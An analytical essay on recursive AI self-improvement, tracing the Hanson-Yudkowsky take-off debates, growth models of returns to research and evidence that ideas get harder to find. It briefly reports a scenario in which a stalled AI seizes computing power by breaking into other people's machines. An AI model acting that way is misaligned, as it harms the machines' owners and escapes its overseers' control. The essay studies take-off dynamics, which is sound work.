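# Diminishing returns, poor ideas and the speed of AI self-improvement

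## The objection, the reply and what "halt" could mean

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, or a successor, which then does the same. Nobody has watched this process run for long, and the people who study it disagree about how it would behave. It might speed up until AI far surpassed human ability, or it might run out of improvements it can make and stall. The disagreement is decades old, but it now matters in practice because AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

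The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

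"Unquestionably" is stronger than the premises allow. A machine that can design a better machine might design one only slightly better, and the next step might be harder. The philosopher David Chalmers later recast the argument as a mathematical induction. As *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises it, if each system can build a slightly more capable one, then enough generations lead to superintelligence. The induction depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Most of the dispute is about whether this thesis holds.

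### One round of the loop

A self-improvement loop runs in rounds. Take a company that wants its next language model to learn more from the same training data.

The round starts with proposals, such as a different order for the data, a new formula for adjusting the model as it trains, or a change to the layout of the network. A language model can easily write hundreds of them, but the company cannot try them all, so somebody has to choose. Researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at picking the problems and experiments worth pursuing.

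Engineers then test the change by training two small models, one with it and one without, and comparing their scores. The checker is whatever is used to judge whether a change is an improvement. Here it is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score; in other fields it may be a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a human reviewer. The hit rate is the share of proposals that turn out to be real improvements. Engineers include the changes that pass in a full training run, which produces a new model that does part of the proposing, choosing and testing in the next round. The generation time is the calendar time all of this takes.

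A round can go wrong at any step, but testing and choosing have drawn the most attention. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that every improvement loop depends on its checker. They rank checkers from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest, and observe that the self-improvement demonstrated so far follows the same order. They treat deciding which ideas to check as a separate problem, which a better checker does not solve. Even with a good checker, "better" can be hard to define. Yampolskiy gives the example of two programs, one stronger at chess and the other at poker, where it is unclear which is the improvement.

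People still take part in most of these steps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told outside evaluators that its research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous AI work. A loop is also not remarkable in itself. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input to its own production, and many old technologies fit that description without having led to runaway growth.

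### The objection

Anyone who searches for improvements tends to find the easy ones first. Each further gain then takes more effort, and idea difficulty is the rate at which that effort rises. An AI system that improves itself would run out of easy improvements just as a human research team does, and on this view it would end up generating ideas that mostly fail. People were already arguing about this in 1998.

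The loop could slow even if the system never ran out of proposals, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a system proposes 100 ideas in each round, and 20 of them work in the first round, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. Each success then takes an average of 5 tests in the first round, 10 in the second and 20 in the third. If each test uses about the same resources whether or not the idea works, the resources needed per success double each round.

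Yampolskiy offers a cleaner example from ordinary software. An optimising compiler is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, and a programmer can feed it its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. (The percentages are illustrative, not measured.) The gains stop because the faster compiler has the same fixed set of rewriting rules as the slow one, and once it has made every change to its own code that those rules allow, further passes change nothing.

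### Efficiency, capability and the point about speed

The compiler also illustrates a related argument, that making a system faster or smaller does not by itself make it better at finding improvements. The system searches the same ideas in the same way and finishes sooner.

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of improvement. An efficiency improvement lets a system do the same work with less time, memory or computing power ("compute"). A capability improvement lets it do work it could not do before with any practical amount of those resources. For example, an update that lets a photo app sort ten thousand pictures by date in one second instead of ten is an efficiency improvement. An update that lets the app find pictures when the user types "dog on a beach" is a capability improvement if the old version could search only by date and file name, because that version could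 not have done this however long it ran.

The crudest kind of search shows most clearly how little extra speed can help. Yampolskiy describes a method that considers every possible program up to some length and keeps one that it can prove to be better. If such a program exists, the method will find it. But each extra binary digit doubles the number of candidates, so a computer a thousand times faster can reach programs only about ten digits longer in the same time. Knowing slightly better where to look would help this kind of search more than an enormous increase in speed.

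A current version of the argument concerns swarms of AI agents, meaning many copies of a model working in parallel. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, where the gains diminish quickly and may even level off. He concedes there is less experimental data than he would like.

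The point about speed is sound, but speed still matters. If a system's hit rate holds steady, halving the generation time doubles the progress made in a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes, estimates that an AI researcher running ten times faster than a human, around the clock, would do about 50 times as much work a week. It could therefore do far more searching than the person it replaces, even if it were no more inventive.

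The distinction between efficiency and capability improvements is also blurry. If a company finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, it can keep the saving or use the full amount of compute to train a more capable model. So an efficiency improvement in training can become a capability improvement one round later. Making a finished model cheaper to run doesn't directly lead to a more capable one, though the company can use the saving to run more attempts.

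### The reply

People who expect acceleration generally grant that the easy improvements go first, but they reply that the system searching for improvements can itself get better at finding them. A compiler that has optimised itself still has the same rules, whereas a new AI model may have better research taste than its predecessor, and so may easily find improvements that the old one could not find at all. Yampolskiy's definition requires a recursively self-improving system to get better at getting better. In theory, such a system would escape diminishing returns. He knew of no working example when he wrote, and he left open whether an advanced system would improve faster because it is more capable, or a new one would because it has more easy improvements left to make.

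Noahpinion frames the whole debate as whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The objection establishes that one effect slows the loop and the reply that another speeds it up, but neither settles the question alone, because the outcome depends on the sizes of both effects.

### Four things that "halt" can mean

An objector who predicts that self-improvement will "halt" may mean that progress will stop. More often, the argument supports only the weaker claim that progress will slow, with each gain taking longer than the last. Progress could also continue at a constant rate or accelerate. The table gives an invented example of each of these four outcomes, where a "gain" is one doubling of the system's efficiency.

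| Outcome | Years taken by successive doublings | Doublings completed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 1, 1, then no more | 2 |
| Each gain takes longer | 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 3 |
| Constant rate | 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on | 10 |
| Acceleration | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on | no limit; they all fall within two years |

Progress can stop outright only if there is a ceiling. Some tasks have one. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, and no program can improve on perfect play. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point to kernels, the low-level routines that run a model's arithmetic on its chips. A kernel that already reaches 50% of the possible efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have a long way to go. Diminishing returns alone do not produce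 a stop, so an argument that progress will end because ideas get harder to find also has to show that there is a ceiling.

The second outcome is easy to mistake for the third. In the second row of the table, the system reaches 2 times its starting efficiency after one year, 4 times after three years and 8 times after seven. Its efficiency rises by the same amount every year, but its percentage growth keeps falling. Whether such a system is "slowing down" depends on the measure, a difficulty that Yampolskiy also raises.

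In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the times add up to two years, and on paper the system passes every finite level by then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. No physical system could do that, so real progress would have to fall below the curve at some point. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a milder condition, in which AI alone can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing hardware. In their models, the growth rate falls, stays constant or rises depending on the strength of the feedback, and it stays constant only at the exact strength that separates the other two cases.

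Their proviso about outside inputs matters a good deal when reading real trends, because AI companies have been adding chips and people every year. Steady progress under those conditions is compatible with a self-improvement loop that would slow sharply if the additions ended.

One system can also pass through several of these outcomes in turn. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of model-building it is good at. A spurt ends when those parts approach their ceilings, or when the parts AI cannot help with hold back the rest.

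### Fast and slow take-off

Take-off speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. A fast take-off is also called a hard take-off or "FOOM", and a slow one is also called a soft take-off. There is no agreed number of months or years that separates the two.

Suppose, arbitrarily, that "far beyond" means ten doublings. At the rates in the table, the accelerating system gets there in just under two years, the constant one takes ten years, and the one whose gains take longer each time takes 1,023 years. Fast take-off therefore normally requires acceleration that lasts long enough to reach that level. It could also happen at a constant rate if that rate were already very high, since at one doubling a month, ten doublings take ten months. Slow take-off can happen at a constant rate, or at a falling one if it falls gently.

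Even if progress stops completely, whether there is a take-off depends on the level at which it stops. If it stops near human ability, there is no take-off of either kind. Yampolskiy accepts that physics and mathematics impose upper limits, but thinks current systems are probably very far below them, so progress could produce what people today would call superintelligence before it ended. Noahpinion adds that steady progress can be startling even when nobody counts it as an intelligence explosion. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians.

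### What kinds of evidence there are

Reasoning from first principles can show which premises an argument needs, but it is poor at estimating how large an effect is, and it can mislead. For example, Yampolskiy sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible, on the grounds that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as that agent. The proof works only if a program's current abilities include everything it could eventually build, and even then it leaves open how fast the program could build it.

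Growth models can be used to calculate how strong diminishing returns and the feedback from AI-assisted research would each have to be for progress to speed up or slow down, but the data to put into them are weak. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. They also list many figures they would need that only AI companies could provide.

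Experiments on self-improving programs can show whether improvement levels off as the loop repeats. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed tests improvement against a fixed outside checker, usually with a person auditing the results. Gains under those conditions are real, but they may not carry over to research where nobody has a reliable checker. Experiments on machine-generated research ideas address the objection more directly, since they can measure what fraction of proposals hold up when someone carries them out. But each experiment covers particular models at a particular time, and the objection is about how that fraction changes over many rounds.

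Measurements at AI companies cover the real process at full scale, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Hardware was also still growing, so a rise in speed over one year does not establish that the loop could sustain the rise without that growth.

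Forecasts combine all of this with judgement, and they are most useful for showing which assumption their conclusions depend on most. Naam (2026) made the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in late September. Six weeks later, with the METR results available, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

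## The argument from first principles, from 1998 onward

In September 1998, subscribers to an email list called Extropians were arguing about whether machines more intelligent than people would bring explosive growth. Two of them, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave versions of the objection and the reply that people still use. Hanson was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later became an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky had written a long web page about designing an AI that could improve itself, and later became a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They had very little to observe, because EURISKO, the self-improving program they both discussed, had stalled years earlier. They mostly reasoned about how a more capable program would have to work.

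### Speed, efficiency and intelligence

In the part of the discussion about hardware, Hanson quoted an essay to the list in which Yudkowsky supposed that computers as able as human engineers take over the design of faster computers. They need two years to double computer speed. The next doubling takes another two years of their thinking time, but they now think twice as fast, so only one calendar year passes. The one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, computing power on paper becomes infinite after four years.

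This result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the second would need four years of thought, which would take two calendar years at double speed. Every later doubling would also take two calendar years, so progress would be steady. The replies appear in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Hanson objected that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the growing number of people working on hardware, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that loop might produce exponential growth, but not why the growth would be explosive.

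Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate feedback and did not think it plausible as it stood. Among other things, it included increases in speed but not in intelligence. A few days later, in *Re: AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) distinguished three quantities. Power is the raw number of computing operations per second. Optimization is the speed and size of the code, so a system is more optimized than another if it finds the same solution in the same time with half the processing power or memory. Intelligence is the ability to do interesting things with code or to invent new technology. He admitted that intelligence was not well defined and suggested measuring it on particular programming tasks. His "optimization" is close to what the previous section called efficiency, and his "intelligence" is close to capability.

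Yudkowsky used the optimizing compiler as an example of why the difference matters. He wrote that running such a compiler on itself "doesn't go to infinity", and he considered optimization useless except where it frees up power for more intelligence.

In 2008 he considered a harder case, a compiler that never has time to search through all the possible optimizations. A faster version would find more of them in the same time, so a second pass would speed it up further. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster. If 20% more searching brings 20% more improvement, which he thought unrealistically generous, the second pass takes the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, and the total never exceeds 25%. When the ratio between successive gains is fixed like this, the process runs away only if each gain is at least as large as the one before.

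In *Why AI may not foom*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor concluded that software improvements can take a self-improving AI only so far because efficiency has a limit. But that limit applies to how efficiently a program does a given task, and it does not constrain a program that learns to do something new.

### Hanson's list of ideas

Yudkowsky had claimed that an AI redesigning itself would make large jumps or none. Hanson (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, accepted this for the sake of argument and supposed that every idea either fails completely or improves the AI by 10%. The AI always has a list of ideas to try and some indication of which are more promising. It must evaluate each idea and implement the ones that work.

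As the AI improves, it can evaluate and implement ideas faster. But it will have tried the most promising ideas first, so each success takes more evaluation and more work to implement than the last. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should improve faster than the problems get harder, since this had not happened in comparable fields such as computer hardware.

An example with invented numbers shows what the answer to his question depends on. Suppose testing ideas takes up nearly all of the system's time, and each success makes the system 10% faster and multiplies its hit rate by some factor *q*. After each success, the system runs 1.1 times as many tests a day, and each test is *q* times as likely to succeed, so the next success takes 1/(1.1 × *q*) times as long as the last one. The table follows a system that starts with one test a day and a hit rate of 10%, so its first success takes ten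 days on average.

| Fall in hit rate after each success | Time to next success, compared with the last | Hit rate after ten successes | Days needed for the eleventh success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.957 | 6.0% | 6.4 |
| 9.1% | 1 | 3.9% | 10 |
| 20% | 1.136 | 1.1% | 36 |

In the first row, the system's ideas get steadily worse, but its progress still accelerates because testing speeds up by more than the hit rate falls. So showing that an AI's ideas will get worse does not show that it will slow down. In the last row, progress does slow down, and each doubling of the system's speed takes about two and a half times as long as the one before, but progress never stops. Only a hit rate of zero would stop it, because then even a thousand times as many tests would find nothing.

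The break-even point depends on how much each success is worth. If a success made the system only 2% faster, progress would slow as soon as the hit rate fell by more than about 2% with each success. The table leaves out the rising cost of implementation, which Hanson included and makes slowing more likely. It also assumes that a faster system tests ideas faster. If each test were an experiment of fixed length on a fixed number of machines, any fall in the hit rate would slow progress.

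### A new list at each level

Yudkowsky welcomed the argument and accepted much of it. He agreed that at any one level of intelligence, progress is easy at first and gets harder later. He thought human research looks steadier because researchers differ so much, so when most are stuck, an unusual mind eventually comes along. He imagined a world in which every physicist has the same ability. They would make no progress on gravity until they were all Newtons, then make a burst of discoveries, then remain Newtons for centuries until they all became Einsteins. He thought an AI working alone would follow a similar pattern, with a spurt of ideas at each new level of intelligence and then a levelling off.

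He cared about whether the spurt reaches the next level. He compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder. Each rung lengthens the climber's arms, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the arms grow long enough to reach the next rung, the climb continues. A climber who hasn't reached it after four tries will almost certainly not reach it by the sixteenth, and has to hang there until a person gives them a boost.

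The invented numbers can be extended to this case. The system in the last row of the table has a hit rate that falls by 20% after each success. Its first five successes take about 66 days and make it 1.6 times as fast. If those five successes also raise it to a new level of intelligence, with a fresh list of ideas that again starts at a 10% hit rate, the next five take only about 41 days. Progress then accelerates from level to level, even though it slows within each one.

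Hanson replied that the same argument seemed to apply at the broader level. A programmer also has a list of ideas for changing an AI's fundamental architecture and tries the best ones first. In the example, each new list would then start with a lower hit rate than the last. If the second list started at 6.2% instead of 10%, its five successes would take as long as the first five, and with any lower starting rate they would take longer.

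Yudkowsky clarified that he meant the levels an AI pushes itself through, rather than the ones a programmer tries. Each jump in intelligence lets the AI come up with a new list of ideas, and if it can't produce one, the jump was too small and the AI has stalled. Hanson granted that an AI could add ideas to its list and rank them again as it improved. But he said the same was true of many familiar ways intelligence had grown, and these had rarely produced growth faster than exponential. He asked for an argument that AI should be different.

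Both positions are coherent. The two men disagreed about how much the starting hit rate falls from one list to the next, compared with how much faster the system gets at working through a list. Neither had a measurement of either quantity.

### Whether progress must be "either flat or sharp"

Yudkowsky also argued that steady progress was unlikely whatever those numbers turned out to be. In a message headed *[Fwd: AI big wins]* (1998), he considered the equation *y′* = *f*(*y*), in which the growth rate of a system's ability, *y′*, depends only on its current ability, *y*. He claimed that for any reasonable function *f*, the resulting curve is "either flat or sharp".

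This is mathematically wrong. Suppose *y* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *f*(*y*). If *f*(*y*) is the square root of *y*, the first three doublings take 0.83, 1.17 and 1.66 units of time, each about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the doublings never end. If *f*(*y*) is *y*, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 0.69 units. If *f*(*y*) is *y* squared, the doublings take ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and *y* becomes infinite after one unit. Only the last of these curves is sharp in Yudkowsky's sense, and none of them is flat.

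Hanson had already raised this objection in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted. If each addition to intelligence speeds up further improvement by less than the one before, growth is slower than exponential. If each addition speeds it up by more, growth is faster than exponential but may still be very slow for a long time. Many functions fit neither description.

Yudkowsky also put the claim in terms of a series, in which the AI makes an improvement, the improved AI makes another, and the gains add up. He could see no realistic way for this to give steady progress. But gains can keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. This happens with gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, whose total passes 5 after 83 steps and 10 after 12,367.

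In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow any of the equations. He also made a better argument, that improvements come in lumps. An AI cannot use the same trick twice, so a small gain from optimization is probably followed by none, while a big one frees enough power for a major redesign.

How smoothly AI improves depends on whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones, because many small gains would average out into a fairly smooth curve. Hanson thought it came from many small ones. He argued that if half a dozen insights were enough, someone could write them on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences but still takes years to understand.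 That is a fair answer to this argument, but it does not show that most progress comes from large insights.

Yudkowsky, too, presumed that with fixed computing power the gains from software improvement would add up to a finite total. He called a small total a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough, and the key question for him was whether the AI could invent powerful new technology by the time it stalled. Hanson complained that this merely listed a breakthrough as one logical possibility among many. Still, a proof that self-improvement must eventually run out would not have refuted Yudkowsky.

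### The 2008 debate

The two men resumed the argument in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts with later material. Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to keep using its tools to improve those tools until it can take over most industries. He wrote that groups of tools sometimes improve one another quickly, but that these bursts usually run out. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

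Hanson used Douglas Engelbart as a real example. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community.

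Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how strongly each improvement feeds back into the next. A mouse makes a programmer slightly more productive, but people still do nearly all the work of inventing a better mouse. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking improves the thing that does the inventing. The example of Engelbart is therefore good evidence about the effects of weak feedback, but much poorer evidence about the effects of strong feedback.

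In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the claim about flat and sharp curves. He argued that a process that starts to improve itself should either peter out or "go FOOM". Returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate for it to pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole" between the two. He mocked the story in which an intelligent designer makes the easy improvements first and then slows to a halt, and asked why the easy improvements should run out at or below human level instead of far above it. That is a good question for anyone who expects an early halt, but it doesn't refute Hanson's argument, because he had predicted only that ideas would get harder to find.

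Readers disputed Yudkowsky's "keyhole" argument in the comments. One asked how he could rule out a gentle take-off while also saying that nobody could predict the course of a fast one numerically. He replied that people can estimate the size of a target without knowing exactly where an object will go. Another reader pointed out that the rate in the equation for exponential growth can take any value, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow.

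Yudkowsky then restated his claim as one about timescales. An AI might improve at any of a huge range of speeds, and only a small part of that range would look gradual to people, so its progress would probably seem either stuck or explosive. This version avoids the mathematical mistake, but it relies on the AI's speed being independent of human speed. One commenter objected that the AI's progress would start on a human timescale, because people would do all the work of improving it until it was very intelligent, and it would depend on the human economy for some time afterwards.

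So far this objection has held up well, since the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is neither flat nor vertical. But that speed-up was not the work of AI alone, so it does not show what would happen if an AI improved itself without people or new hardware.

*Hard Takeoff* also describes how a stalled AI might start improving again, by renting much more computing power or seizing it by breaking into other people's machines. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast at improving itself, which he still thought was a considerable speed-up. More computing power can restart progress, but it doesn't change the trend that slowed it. In the worst row of the hit-rate table, after about eighteen further successes, each success would again take as long as it had before the tenfold speed-up.

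Hanson allowed that growth could accelerate. In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he said that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each made growth a hundred or more times faster. He mainly disputed that one small project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, and he called even this a small chance worth protecting against. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) granted that an AI able to redesign minds would be something new. But he added that growth rates had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, although dozens of factors had affected growth. This record is a reason for doubt if AI research done by AI is just one more factor of the same kind, which Yudkowsky denied.

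### The bootstrap fallacy

Sceptics within AI research called the idea that a program could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because for decades every program that was supposed to do so had stopped improving at a low level. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, accepted that this was true of many particular programs and asked whether it had to be true of all possible ones.

He used "universality" to mean the level of ability, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself without limit. Human-level intelligence might not be enough. People might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another just as intelligent, without any of them producing something better.

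Hall also tried to separate universality from speed. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He admitted that it is hard not to call such a machine more powerful than a human. But he wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would take off.

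The case for calling runaway self-improvement a fallacy rests partly on animals. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. No individual person has shown runaway self-improvement either. A more technical argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations over others before it has seen much evidence. Strong assumptions make learning fast but restrict what the learner can discover, while weak ones let it learn almost anything in principle, but too slowly to solve problems of any size. On this view, any program that learns fast enough to be useful will eventually get stuck.

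Against this, Hall pointed out that evolution also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds. By the sceptics' reasoning, it should have stopped improving at single-celled life. He found science the most convincing example. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may cling to a mistaken theory, but the scientific community seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn, because different people bring different assumptions and eventually someone has the right ones. If engineers can build one machine with the intelligence of a research scientist, they can build a community of them, so Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

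Yudkowsky was more skeptical of communities, and argued in *Hard Takeoff* that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to one another are less capable than a single mind that holds everything they know. If he is right, Hall's community is an inefficient way to get past the point where individuals get stuck, though on Hall's view a single AI with one way of thinking may be especially likely to get stuck.

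Hall expected a slower take-off than many people imagined, because AI would first have to reach the level of research scientists, and many such AIs would be needed. In support, he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction has failed, since AI companies already use their models to write code.

His main argument is good evidence against a fixed ceiling on what a group of minds can discover. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of discovery, because discoveries could continue forever even if each one took more people and money than the last.

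## Growth models and the historical record of ideas getting harder to find

Hanson asked in 1998 why an AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder. Three years earlier the economist Charles Jones had published an equation that turns this into a question about two numbers. Jones wanted to explain why the United States kept adding researchers without growing any faster. People who model AI self-improvement have since borrowed his equation:

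dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's work, A is the level of technology in an economy. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ represents duplication, the progress lost when researchers working in parallel repeat or obstruct one another's work. If λ is 1, there is no loss, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.8, they make progress 1.74 times as fast.

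The exponent β represents idea difficulty. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is zero, a fixed team raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the same team's growth rate by 29%, and if β is 1, each doubling halves it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy ideas that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

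So whenever β is above zero, the progress of a team of fixed size slows over time, which is the objection in mathematical form. In Jones's account, the economy kept growing steadily because the number of researchers kept rising.

### When the AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the amount of compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what happens when this goes into Jones's equation. The growth rate becomes:

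growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now has two effects. It doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With compute fixed, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Equivalently, it accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and stays at a constant percentage rate if r is exactly 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point but usually takes a different value elsewhere.)

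People call this ratio the returns to research because, if research effort has been growing at a steady rate, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done. If r is 2, for example, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient.

The table shows two hypothetical cases. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

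| | λ = 0.8, β = 1 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Time for ten doublings, in units of the first | 20 | 7.5 |
| Time for twenty doublings, in units of the first | 101 | 11 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take about ten years in the left-hand case and a little under four years in the right-hand case. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress still accelerates in the right-hand case, even though it has more duplication.

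In the left-hand case, growth slows but never stops, because the equation sets no upper limit on A. Efficiency grows roughly as the fifth power of time, so it falls further and further behind an exponential but eventually passes any given level.

In the right-hand case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first. No real system could follow the curve that far, but Ord argues that the model could still describe a large rise in A before breaking down, just as an exponential often describes the start of a process that later levels off.

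The two cases are also relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that a gradual take-off would need returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. He was right that only one value of r gives exactly steady growth, but values near 1 give nearly steady growth for a long time. Ten doublings take ten times as long as the first at a constant rate, and 7.5 and 20 times as long in these two cases. If the first doubling took a year, many people would call both cases gradual.

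### How fast a slowing process can be

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson apply this kind of model to the moment when AI can do every task in AI research. They use "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating with hardware held fixed and no human researchers needed, and they call the alternative a fizzle.

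Eth and Davidson suppose for illustration that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They guess that the best AI systems improve at roughly that rate now, with new hardware and extra spending included. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

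These figures leave out duplication, which would bring both cases closer to a constant rate. For example, when r is 0.8 and there is no duplication, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, compared with 1.15 in the table above. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but working out how sharply requires knowing λ and β separately.

Forethought also expects r to fall eventually. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. Nobody knows how much better that program would be than the first fully automated researchers, or whether r would drop below 1 long before software became that good.

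### The record outside AI

The best-known evidence on idea difficulty comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Many growth models had assumed that a fixed number of researchers could produce a constant percentage growth rate. Bloom and his colleagues tested that assumption by measuring research productivity, defined as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated this number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This method counts spending on equipment as well as people, and it gives less weight to less talented recruits if firms pay them less.

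"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate held fairly steady from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose by a factor of 18, so by the end each researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Estimates of this fall range from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26, depending on whose spending is included in the industry total. For Intel alone, the fall is a factor of 347.

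Farming looks similar. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed grew 23-fold, while the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 52. If research on protecting corn from pests and weeds is included, productivity fell by a factor of 12. The one exception was cotton, where research productivity rose slightly on this wider measure.

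In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from a disease with the number of publications about it. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines American companies listed on the stock market, in case its case studies were unrepresentative. Among 469 firms tracked across three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell by an average factor of 9, although it rose at about 12% of the firms. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years on average.

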